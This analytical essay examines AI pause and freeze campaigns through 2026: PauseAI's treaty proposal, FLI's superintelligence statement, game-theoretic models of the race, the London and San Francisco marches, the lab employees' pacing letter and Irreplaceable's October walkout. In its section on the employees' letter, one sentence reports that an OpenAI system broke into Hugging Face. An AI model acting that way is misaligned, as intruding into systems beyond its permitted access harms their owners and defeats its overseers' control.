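In 2026 PauseAI's national groups ran a joint campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which da Rui and Fournes describe as using worries about employment as "an accessible entry point" to a conversation about extinction. In France volunteers held demonstrations in three cities and collected more than seventy personal testimonies. Yet the 2025 proposal contains no measure to replace lost income. Elmore lists unemployment and how much inequality a society can bear among the problems people would have time to work on once a pause began.

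PauseAI is also concerned about harms other than extinction. It says on its website that AI "threatens our democracy, our technology, and our species", and it has pages on cyberattacks and environmental damage. The 2025 proposal would ban training on copyrighted material, partly to slow the growth of inequality, and would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. In March 2026 the group was among the backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

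A founding director of PauseAI Australia, responding to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He added that volunteers work to keep the message to politicians and journalists on extinction. The leadership sees drift from that message as a real danger and does not want the group associated with "general anti-AI sentiment".

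PauseAI's condition for lifting the pause directly addresses only one of these other concerns, the concentration of power, through the demand for democratic control. It addresses disinformation indirectly, because the agency would test whether a model can manipulate people. It does not address unemployment, so if a system were safe and enough governments accepted it, training could resume however many people were out of work.

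### A rival that carries on

Many people's first objection to a pause is that China, or whichever country is behind, would keep going. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* makes the more general point that a conditional pause relies on states to restrain a technology that they increasingly associate with "survival, influence, and military advantage".

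PauseAI wants a treaty because it does not expect any single company or country to pause alone. Its *Theory of Change* says each has too much to gain from being first. It describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

Whether the race really has this structure depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. Suppose a government considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, and puts the chance that its own programme ends in catastrophe at *p*. If its rival has stopped, then carrying on alone is worth

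(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*

compared with stopping too. This is positive only if *p* is below 10%. A government that thinks the risk is higher has a selfish reason to stop, provided that it believes the rival has stopped. If the rival is still racing, most of the danger remains whatever the government does, and by stopping it only gives up its chance of winning.

A pause therefore needs governments that fear the technology and can check on one another. Da Rui and Fournes are trying to spread that fear. They write that AI research would end tomorrow if everyone believed what the leaders of the frontier labs believe. Those leaders continue their work despite holding these beliefs, which counts against the claim, but people who don't trust their rivals to stop would likely do the same.

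PauseAI's evidence on China is mixed. Its FAQ, parts of which are now dated, notes that China regulated AI more strictly than almost any other country, kept chatbots from the public until September 2023, and was the only country to mention a possible pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI. Da Rui and Fournes add that a Communist Party plenum in 2024 called for systems to oversee AI safety, and that an official Chinese framework in 2025 listed loss of control among the risks to track. They also report that Beijing is preparing to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. Like the American labs, a government can worry about losing control of AI and still want to be first. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, so it has little means of pressing its case there.

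PauseAI proposes economic sanctions, and in extreme cases perhaps military intervention, against countries that break the treaty. On this point it is closer to Yudkowsky than to FLI. It cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as proof that countries can give up a technology together. Neither is a close match for AI, because armies had little need of blinding lasers and industry had found substitutes for CFCs, whereas governments expect AI to bring them wealth and military power.

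Da Rui and Fournes think a treaty needs a public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical plan, and probably a shocking event that opens a brief window for action. They don't claim that a treaty is within reach today. PauseAI tries to supply the public pressure. At a conference it held in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

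### Catching a secret training run

PauseAI's plan for detecting cheating relies mainly on monitoring hardware. As Tegmark had pointed out, very few companies make the necessary chips. The agency could record who buys the chips, track their location, and require them to have built-in usage reporting. Inspectors would visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. They could also look for unusual electricity use and payments, and the treaty would reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks non-state groups could not secretly gather enough hardware until at least a decade after the big technology companies could build human-level AI.

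The most detailed version of this idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of operations in a training run and enforce the limits by tracking chips and checking what their owners do with them. They believe this would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but write that the political will does not exist yet and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective.

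In MIRI's *Summary*, the coalition's executive council, at first just the United States and China, would decide unanimously and approve inspections of suspected sites. A technical body would keep the thresholds up to date, and in an emergency its director could change them for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Requiring unanimity would give each country a veto, which PauseAI wanted to avoid. MIRI's version is probably more realistic, since neither country is likely to let the other's allies outvote it on national security, but it would let a country suspected of cheating block an inspection of itself.

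Chip tracking works best against large training runs, and the runs needed for a given result are getting smaller. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose's estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1,000 in about 41 years. If, as seems plausible, better methods also halved the calculation needed every year, the same drop would take only about 12 years. By then, someone violating a pause would no longer need a data centre that inspectors could find.

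PauseAI foresees this, so its proposal goes well beyond chips. It would consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting hardware improvements. In 2025 it compared the publication restrictions to bans on illegal pornography. The 2026 version cites biosecurity, where scientists already withhold some dangerous findings. PauseAI admits that software is harder to trace than hardware. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) likewise acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. A researcher trying only to cut a hospital's costs, for instance, might find a way to train models with half the computing power.

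Verification therefore looks good enough for a pause of several years, but much weaker for one lasting decades. How long the pause would need to last depends on the condition for lifting it.

### If nobody can guarantee safety

PauseAI accepts that the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend may have no solution. "In that case, we should never allow training of such systems", it writes in the 2025 proposal. PauseAI calls the pause "temporary" in the opening line, but the pause would end only if researchers solve this problem.

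Bostrom has worried that fear of AI might one day grow so strong that people never get its benefits and have to face other dangers without its help. PauseAI replies that it has a clear condition for resuming development and would restrict only the largest general models. That answers the worry about a vague taboo, but the pause would have the same effect as a taboo if nobody could meet the condition.

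The harder problem, which biologists also faced in 1974, is how to study a danger without doing the work that might cause it. PauseAI says the agency could approve some larger training runs if it was sure they were safe, but the research is supposed to provide that assurance. The solution would be to make each model only slightly stronger than the last and to accept evidence that falls short of proof. If that fails, PauseAI suggests that people might use other technologies to raise their own intelligence, though no one could say when that would happen.

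Elmore makes a better case for what a pause could achieve without any new models. Academic papers are so slow to appear that they usually describe AI models at least a year old, and most people with access to the newest models work for AI companies or depend on those companies. If the models stopped changing, independent scientists could catch up and reach a consensus without relying on the industry. Elmore leaves open the possibility that they might conclude AI has to stay below a certain level forever.

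Stop AI, a group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, takes that as its starting point. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, so it would not accept any safety result as a reason to resume development. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, while PauseAI keeps its protests peaceful and uses them to show politicians how many voters care.

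## New conditions and street protests, 2025 to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter never settled when the labs could start training again. The institute's next big appeal, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and the work must have "strong public buy-in".

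FLI launched the statement on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as they had in 2023. The other signatories came from a much wider range of backgrounds. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the statement's own site later showed 71,390. A list of open letters on FLI's website gives 134,015, so the true total is uncertain, but even 71,390 is more than twice the 31,810 signatures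 on the 2023 letter.

It is unclear what the prohibition would stop today. In 2023 FLI set its threshold at GPT-4, a product people could already use. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and a developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will reach it. A ban only on training runs certain to produce superintelligence would let every lab carry on as before, one step at a time. If the ban covers any work meant to lead there, it would affect much of what the leading companies do, since many of them have named superintelligence as their goal. The people behind the statement also described it in different ways. Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it", while Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to an ordinary safety requirement.

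### Public consent as a condition

The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not only that it can be, so they would have to trust the company doing the work as well as the method. FLI's phrase "not lifted before", like "at least 6 months", sets only a minimum, so a government could keep the ban after both conditions were met without contradicting the statement.

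The second condition was new for FLI. In 2023 it had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but it gave the public no part in ending the pause. Under the 2025 statement, the ban would stand if people did not want a superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. Aguirre gave the reason at the launch: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." PauseAI already had a democratic condition, but that one concerns who controls a superhuman system rather than whether people want it at all, and it gives the veto to governments.

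Requiring public consent lets worries other than safety affect when development can restart. In the 2023 letter, job losses were a reason to stop but had no bearing on when to restart. FLI's introduction to the 2025 statement puts "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first in its list of concerns and extinction last. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI, or who objects to its effects on art or children, can refuse consent for that reason alone, whether or not FLI has a policy on the issue.

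It needed a way to measure consent but offered none. A poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could give different answers, and it is unclear why consent from Americans should settle the matter for Indians. FLI's own evidence was a US poll. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% may include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under some rules. The 64% figure is better evidence, but it supports FLI's first condition more than its second, because those respondents wanted scientific agreement on safety, not necessarily a public veto.

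Opinion can also shift quickly. Companies could advertise their way to consent, perhaps with help from AI systems that are good at persuasion.

### London, 28 February 2026

Four months later, PauseAI UK organised a march in London with several other groups, including Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Pull the Plug, which campaigns against harms from existing AI products. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025.

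The marchers walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. These numbers are small for a London demonstration, but a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

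PauseAI UK demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that they support a pause in developing advanced AI, as a first step towards binding international rules. The coalition also wanted the British government to "back binding Citizens’ Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions", according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

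In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose residents by lot so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and income. The members hear experts and advocates over several weekends, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. Such an assembly would be a better test of "strong public buy-in" than a poll, because its members have had time to learn what they are consenting to. Ireland convened one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, but it only advised. Parliament decided whether to call the referendum, and voters decided the result. A binding assembly would take a power that parliaments normally keep for themselves, and Transformer notes that earlier movements with the same demand rarely made much progress.

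The two demands could also conflict. An assembly that is free to decide might hear the evidence and vote for AI development to continue, perhaps for medical research. Pull the Plug could accept that result more easily than PauseAI, which wants a pause whatever an assembly concludes. The groups did not have to confront this conflict in February, because neither a pause nor an assembly was close.

In 2023, Mitchell and others had accused FLI of neglecting present harms for the sake of future ones, but in London people with both concerns marched together. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction and other speakers about corporate power, while many in the crowd were most worried about water use, data centres or their own livelihoods. A picture-book author had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Fournes told the marchers that they did not agree on everything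 but had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". Those worried about extinction and those worried about their livelihoods would presumably want quite different things before AI development sped up again.

### San Francisco, March and July 2026

Stop the AI Race, a group whose organisers include Michael Trazzi, kept to a single demand. In September 2025 it protested at Google DeepMind and asked Hassabis to commit publicly to stopping if every other AI lab also stopped. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The campaigners counted this as a first success, though Hassabis had agreed only to argue for a pause and had not committed his company to anything.

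On Saturday 21 March 2026 the group marched from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then xAI's, making the same request of Amodei, Altman and Musk. ABC7 News reported dozens of protesters outside Anthropic. Stop The AI Race's event page later listed 189 people as having gone, but that figure counts registrations.

The second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic in San Francisco. Several groups took part, including PauseAI, and the word "freeze" was already in use. Turnout estimates range from 100 to 350. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) records the demand: "Every major AI lab CEO must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development", on the condition that every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". Sloan came because of the "elegance" of this request and would not have joined a march against AI in general. In London, by contrast,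 the breadth of the complaints had helped to increase turnout.

### How the conditional pledge works

The pledge responds to the excuse executives give most often, that their rivals would not slow down too. Amodei had said in an interview that he wished for five to ten more years, and at Davos that it is very hard to reach an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down". If rivals are the only obstacle, executives should lose nothing by promising to stop when their rivals stop. Stop The AI Race (2026) defines a "pause in principle" as exactly this promise, with independent auditors checking compliance.

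Whether such a promise achieves anything depends on what the executives really prefer. As with governments weighing a treaty, a lab that would rather race on alone gains by cheating once the others stop, so only the auditors could hold it to its word. But a lab that thinks even the winner might lose control would rather stop along with the others. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and public promises can help a good deal in it because each player learns something about the others that it could not otherwise know. The executives talk as if they would rather stop together. They could say so without meaning it, but a chief executive who refused even the conditional promise would give some evidence of wanting to race on.

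If Anthropic promises to stop once OpenAI has stopped, and OpenAI promises to stop once Anthropic has, both can keep their promises and continue training indefinitely. Someone has to set a date for all the companies to stop together. Trazzi treats the promises as a first stage. After that, he told ABC7 News, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI."

If each of *n* labs makes the promise with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is *p*ⁿ. At 80% each, this is about 26% for six labs and 11% for ten. Assuming independence makes these figures too low, because one lab's promise puts pressure on the next, and the campaign used Hassabis's answer in this way. Still, a single refusal releases all the others from their promises. The organisers sometimes wrote "every other lab" and sometimes "every other major lab". The first wording would let a start-up with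 forty employees block a worldwide pause. The second avoids this, but leaves the start-up free to become a major lab while the others wait.

Stop the AI Race specifies who must pause, what they must stop, what triggers the pause and who verifies it, which is more than FLI specified in 2023, but it doesn't say when training may resume. Each lab promises to hold back only if the others do, so in practice the pause would last until one lab broke it, whether or not anyone had learned how to make the models safe.

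### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed it to halting training or release, regardless of what its rivals did, if its models became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company has since dropped that commitment.

In June 2026 Anthropic came close to what the marchers wanted with *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which discusses the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. They write that if there were systems for checking on other developers, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" when others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a forecast, and it leaves the company the option of only slowing down. Lawfare slightly overstated it as a market leader's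 public statement that it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products.

Favaro and Clark also explain why the checking is difficult. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its ingredients have many ordinary uses, and whoever secretly continues could inherit the lead. Satellites can find the largest computer clusters, as Tegmark remarked, without showing whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Favaro and Clark cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that states can build such checks, and add that the checks took decades. They write that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", which Stop the AI Race did not do, but they do not propose answers.

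OpenAI gave elected governments a larger role than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democracies are "uniquely positioned" to ensure responsible development, because they combine innovation with public accountability and can change course through elected representatives. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow frontier development "when needed". OpenAI's position is a weaker answer to the marchers' question than Anthropic's, because Altman and Pachocki made no promise about what OpenAI would do if its competitors stopped, and they listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals.

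### The employees' letter

At the end of July, shortly after the news that an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 within about a day. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

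The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. The blogger thezvi stresses this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and thinks it is why so many could sign. By one count from the first evening, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. People from xAI were conspicuously absent, which matters for any pledge that needs every major lab to take part.

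The letter asks for a way to slow or stop AI development but does not call for a pause, so it does not need to say when one should end. Signatories who seem to disagree about that could therefore all support it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban". A colleague who posts as viemccoy promised to fight against pausing forever and against "endless unachievable gates to proceed".

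Soares, whose institute wants a halt to the race to superintelligence, found the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected most sharply to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He also saw no use in "security measures" once machines are improving themselves in earnest. Others criticized the letter from the opposite side. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories had already addressed Sinofsky's point in the letter by describing the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. That pressure excuses ordinary employees better than it excuses a chief executive, who could have made the conditional promise that week without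 giving anything up immediately.

The letter filled a gap in the protesters' plan, since nobody can keep a promise to stop "if others verifiably stop" without a means of verification. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had already spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems under few clear rules, and that Anthropic had suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government could therefore keep a finished model off the market at short notice, but the employees thought it lacked the tools to stop the training of the next one, at home and abroad.

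### Data centres, bills and jobs

Many more people were fighting AI for reasons that had little to do with frontier models. A big data centre can draw as much electricity as a city, and many also use a lot of water for cooling. A utility that builds power stations and lines to serve one may spread the cost over all its customers, so households can end up paying to supply a building that provides few permanent jobs. (Bills can also fall, if the data centre pays its full share and helps to cover the grid's fixed costs.) In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data-centre project after residents objected to its demand for water and power. That November, voters in Georgia, where electricity rates had risen repeatedly and data centres were multiplying, removed two members of the commission that sets those rates. In Britain, the environmental group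 Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centres on the weekend of the London march and also supported the march, according to Transformer. These campaigns usually want a council to refuse a permit or a company to pay for its own power, and they can win without any agreement among AI labs or with China. But blocking one site may only move the computers to another county, which gives local groups a reason to look for national allies and to support measures such as Sanders's proposed moratorium. Fear of losing work to AI was also spreading, well beyond the towns with data centres. Outside Meta's London office, the marchers shouted a list of things they did not trust the technology companies to protect, starting with their jobs.

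## How the October 2026 freeze demand was formed

Irreplaceable set out in August 2026 to turn these scattered complaints into one national movement. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the climate group 350.org and spent two decades running climate and democracy campaigns, including some at the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026). Irreplaceable's founders presumably knew less about neural networks than the physicists who run FLI or the software firm head who founded PauseAI, but more about organising crowds.

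Irreplaceable argues that the "environmental story and the labor story" of AI are the same, because in both, a handful of billionaires are trying to gather wealth and power. This gives the climate and labour movements a common opponent, but they don't always want the same thing. Construction unions, for example, often support new data centres because building them employs their members.

### A plan for 2030

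Irreplaceable's three aims are a say, a stake and a slowdown. On its website, the group explains "a say" as everyday Americans deciding "how and where AI gets used", "a stake" as an economy that works for everyone and not only for AI companies and their executives, and "a slowdown" as preventing the development of AI systems that "pose existential risks to humans and the planet". The group also hopes AI will speed up science and expand people's creativity, so it does not oppose AI as such.

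Irreplaceable's third aim, a "slowdown", is in effect a demand to ban one class of AI, whatever the pace of the rest, because a company that worked more slowly could still build a dangerous system. On its careers page, Irreplaceable calls for federal policy that "prevents the development of superintelligence that poses existential risks". It is unclear whether the ban would cover a superintelligence that scientists judged to be safe. FLI's 2025 statement would allow one if the public also agreed.

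In August the group hoped to win these aims over several years. They were not conditions for ending a freeze, because it had not yet asked for one. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* gives a timetable. The group would spend 2026 recruiting people angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children. In 2027 it would bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child-safety and climate organisations to develop "a shared federal agenda on AI". During the 2028 election campaign it would press every politician to endorse the three aims, and in 2029 it would push a new president and Congress to pass a law within their first hundred days. Binding rules would be law by 1 January 2030, including "a legal wall" against developing AI that endangers people and the planet.

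The timetable seems to be based on the assumption that little can pass while Donald Trump is president. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, so the first hundred days end around 30 April. That leaves federal agencies eight months to write the rules, which is quick by their standards. The schedule is otherwise sensible for a new organisation with few members. But a campaign to keep companies from building dangerous AI has to succeed before one of them builds it, so anyone who thinks a company could do so by 2029 has reason to find the plan too slow.

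### The warnings of September

People inside the AI companies had already issued warnings when Irreplaceable launched. At the end of July, Altman had spoken of discussing the "need" to slow AI, as Axios reported, and more than 1,200 employees had asked Washington for a way to do so. Irreplaceable still planned for 2030. In September the warnings became much blunter.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, wrote on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of racing straight to "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment (whether AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Two days later Leo Gao, a researcher with five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI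 "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Amodei called for slower gains in capability on 12 September, and Altman warned on 14 September that people could "lose control of the future to AI".

Washington's response was mostly cool. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Democrats wanted to do more but did not control the agenda. Democratic Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Republican Senator Rick Scott asked why anyone expected a Congress that had not passed a budget to "get AI done".

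The heads of the leading AI companies were asking for slower progress and more government oversight, and the government was unwilling to provide either. This gave Irreplaceable, a group that had planned to spend the year recruiting, a reason to make an immediate demand. It started a petition called "Freeze AI Now", whose web address includes the date 202609, and then called a national walkout for 20 October.

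The walkout page supports the idea that the September warnings prompted the change. On it, Irreplaceable quotes seven people, with all the quotes dating from 3 to 14 September: the five from the AI companies, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, and Sanders, who had just introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. It then writes, "The people building AI say it could kill us all." The freeze appears to have been an emergency demand added to a slower campaign. It did not replace the longer plan, which the same page still links to, and on 23 September Aroneanu was due to discuss in a New York bar what a serious policy response would look like "on a 2029 horizon".

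Some of the quotations fall short of calling for a freeze. Amodei and Gao asked only for a slowdown. Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, but Irreplaceable's extract includes only the first. Sanders is the only one of the seven who calls it irresponsible to let the companies make their products any more advanced. A visitor who read the quotations under the headline "Freeze AI Now!" could easily think that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the demand.

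Irreplaceable quotes people who build AI as evidence of the risk of extinction. All seven quotations are about danger or the race between companies, and none mentions jobs, electricity bills or privacy. It adds those complaints itself, on behalf of the public, accusing the companies of "stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate, and surveilling our communities".

The campaign relies on executives' warnings about AI but opposes letting executives decide. These positions are consistent, because people can believe a manufacturer's warning about its own product without wanting the manufacturer to write the safety rules. The digital rights group Fight for the Future took this position on 14 September in a statement, Common Dreams' *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

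Bender had dismissed similar warnings in 2023 as hype that helps to sell AI, and a chief executive does have some reason to make his product sound powerful. That is a much weaker explanation for Coxon, who gave up a job at one of the leading companies. Hubinger and Gao criticised the pace or the dangers of their own employers' work, which doesn't usually help a career. Their sincerity doesn't make their estimates right, since nobody has a reliable method for calculating the chance of human extinction.

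### What the demand says

Irreplaceable asks visitors to its website to "sign the demand: Freeze AI Now". It says it is building a movement for a freeze and that it is time for "the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs". Neither statement includes conditions for resuming development.

The fullest wording of the condition for lifting the freeze seems to come from local organisers at MIT. In their workshop invitation, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, they asked for a pause until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. This wording comes from a sign-up form, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the agreed platform of a national coalition.

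The three conditions resemble the August aims, with some differences. Public oversight is weaker than "a say", because a public body can oversee companies without deciding how and where anyone uses AI, much as a bank regulator oversees lending without choosing the borrowers. "Shared benefits" covers the gains from AI, whereas the August aim of an economy that works for everybody extends beyond AI. Safety is broader than "a slowdown" and could include a chatbot's effect on a child as well as human extinction.

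Reporters described the demand in several other ways. One KQED article said activists called for a freeze on "rapid" AI development, a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails, and more meaningful regulation from Congress. The first could mean only slowing development. The second gives a reason for a pause but does not require it to last until guardrails are set. Congress could satisfy the third without pausing development at all. Boston 25 News reported a call for a national freeze and more public participation in decisions about AI. None of these versions includes a share in the economic gains, so that condition has the weakest support as part of the October demand, although it was plainly one of Irreplaceable's aims.

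How long the freeze would last depends heavily on the wording of the demand. If a plan is enough, a committee could publish one in a few months and the companies could resume work before anyone had carried it out. If the freeze lasts until Congress sets guardrails, its length depends on how quickly Congress acts and what counts as a guardrail. If the August aims are the real conditions, the freeze could end no earlier than around 1 January 2030 under Irreplaceable's own timetable. That is more than 38 months after the walkout, over six times the minimum that FLI requested in 2023. Even then, the freeze would not end completely, because the "legal wall" against the most dangerous systems would remain when other development resumed.

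The slogan also doesn't specify which systems would stop. Taken literally, "Freeze AI" would stop a frontier laboratory from training its next model, a start-up from adapting an existing model for lawyers, and a hospital team from training a small program to read X-rays. PauseAI deliberately exempts programs like the hospital's. Irreplaceable calls its opponents "Big AI", which suggests that it means the largest companies, but the term is a pejorative label and doesn't legally define which companies would have to stop.

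A freeze can begin only after somebody orders it, so "Now" does not give a start date. If Congress orders the freeze, passing the bill will take at least several weeks, and companies that see it coming will have good reason to start their largest training runs early. A law might deal with this by covering runs already in progress, but it would have to define a training run, which the demand doesn't do.

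The demand may be vague partly because the coalition marched in October 2026, before it planned to work out the policy. Irreplaceable had set aside 2027 for developing a shared federal agenda with its allies. A vague demand also lets a nurse who worries about automated care and a researcher who worries about extinction support the same protest, but it makes it harder for the allies to agree later on whether an offer from Congress is enough.

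Within a month, some advocacy groups had gone to court to seek a narrower freeze, on frontier models, until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place, as reported in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026). Lawyers can't ask a judge to freeze AI in general, because a court order has to tell particular defendants what they may not do. The shorter list of conditions again omits shared gains, perhaps because a judge has no obvious way to measure them.

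### The coalition and the walkout

As the walkout approached, Irreplaceable's page listed 22 partner organisations, four more than in an earlier version. They included the environmental groups Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, the Campus Climate Network and Food & Water Watch, and the consumer group Public Citizen. Women's March and UltraViolet work on women's rights, and Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow organise young people. National Nurses United was the only trade union, although several union leaders had helped to found the campaign. Stop the AI Race and Evitable came from the part of the AI protest movement mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. Neither FLI nor PauseAI was on the list.

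Stop the AI Race had spent the year asking each laboratory to promise to pause if all the others did, and in October it joined a call for a freeze without that condition. A federal law would partly meet the condition anyway, because it would stop every American laboratory at once and none would fall behind another. It would not stop laboratories abroad, which the group's original pledge was meant to include.

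The figure of 50 in KQED's description of the walkout counts cities and campuses together, and several campuses can share a city, so it is not a count of cities alone. Irreplaceable's website at one stage listed 22 sites in twelve states and Washington, DC. Nineteen were campuses, and the rest were community walkouts in New Orleans, Portland in Maine, and Leesburg, Georgia. That list was incomplete, since it had no sites in California, New York or Florida, where people also rallied.

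In the Boston area, counting campuses gives a higher total than counting rallies. Boston University, Northeastern, the University of Massachusetts Boston, MIT and Wellesley College each had an entry on Irreplaceable's list, but organisers expected their students, along with others from Harvard and Tufts, to meet at a single rally outside the Massachusetts State House from 1 to 3 p.m. The number of separate rallies across the country was therefore probably below 50.

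Where reporters gave a turnout, it was small. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's campus at Purchase, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026), and others walked out at Fordham University. If all 50 places had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been 1,200, but this is only a rough guide because the Boston rally may well have been larger. The July march in San Francisco drew at least a hundred people, but it was on a Saturday, whereas the walkout fell on a Tuesday and divided its supporters among many towns.

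Earlier protests mostly took place outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco and London. The October protests included walkouts planned at the University of Central Oklahoma, Salisbury University in Maryland and the University of Arkansas, all far from any frontier AI lab. Each campus is in a House member's district, which is useful to a campaign seeking a federal law, and the walkout came two weeks before the midterm elections.

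Participants gave reasons, such as jobs and education, that had little to do with frontier models. Ryan Dolinsky, a final-year student of mathematics, computer science and social sciences at Purchase, feared that AI would replace coding and other entry-level jobs. Zoe Marks, also in her final year, worried about learning and said, "People can't write basic essays." Quincy Aust, a first-year student at Fordham, described AI as dangerous and unregulated. In San Francisco, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Another read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", a complaint about unelected tech leaders that also appeared in FLI's 2023 letter.

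A freeze would do little to help Dolinsky or Marks directly. The models that write code and student essays already exist, and a freeze in the 1980s sense would leave them on the market. Employers could keep replacing junior programmers with them, and would probably get better at it with practice. Dolinsky would avoid competing with the next generation of models, which would help somewhat, but a new graduate looking for work this year is already competing with the current ones.

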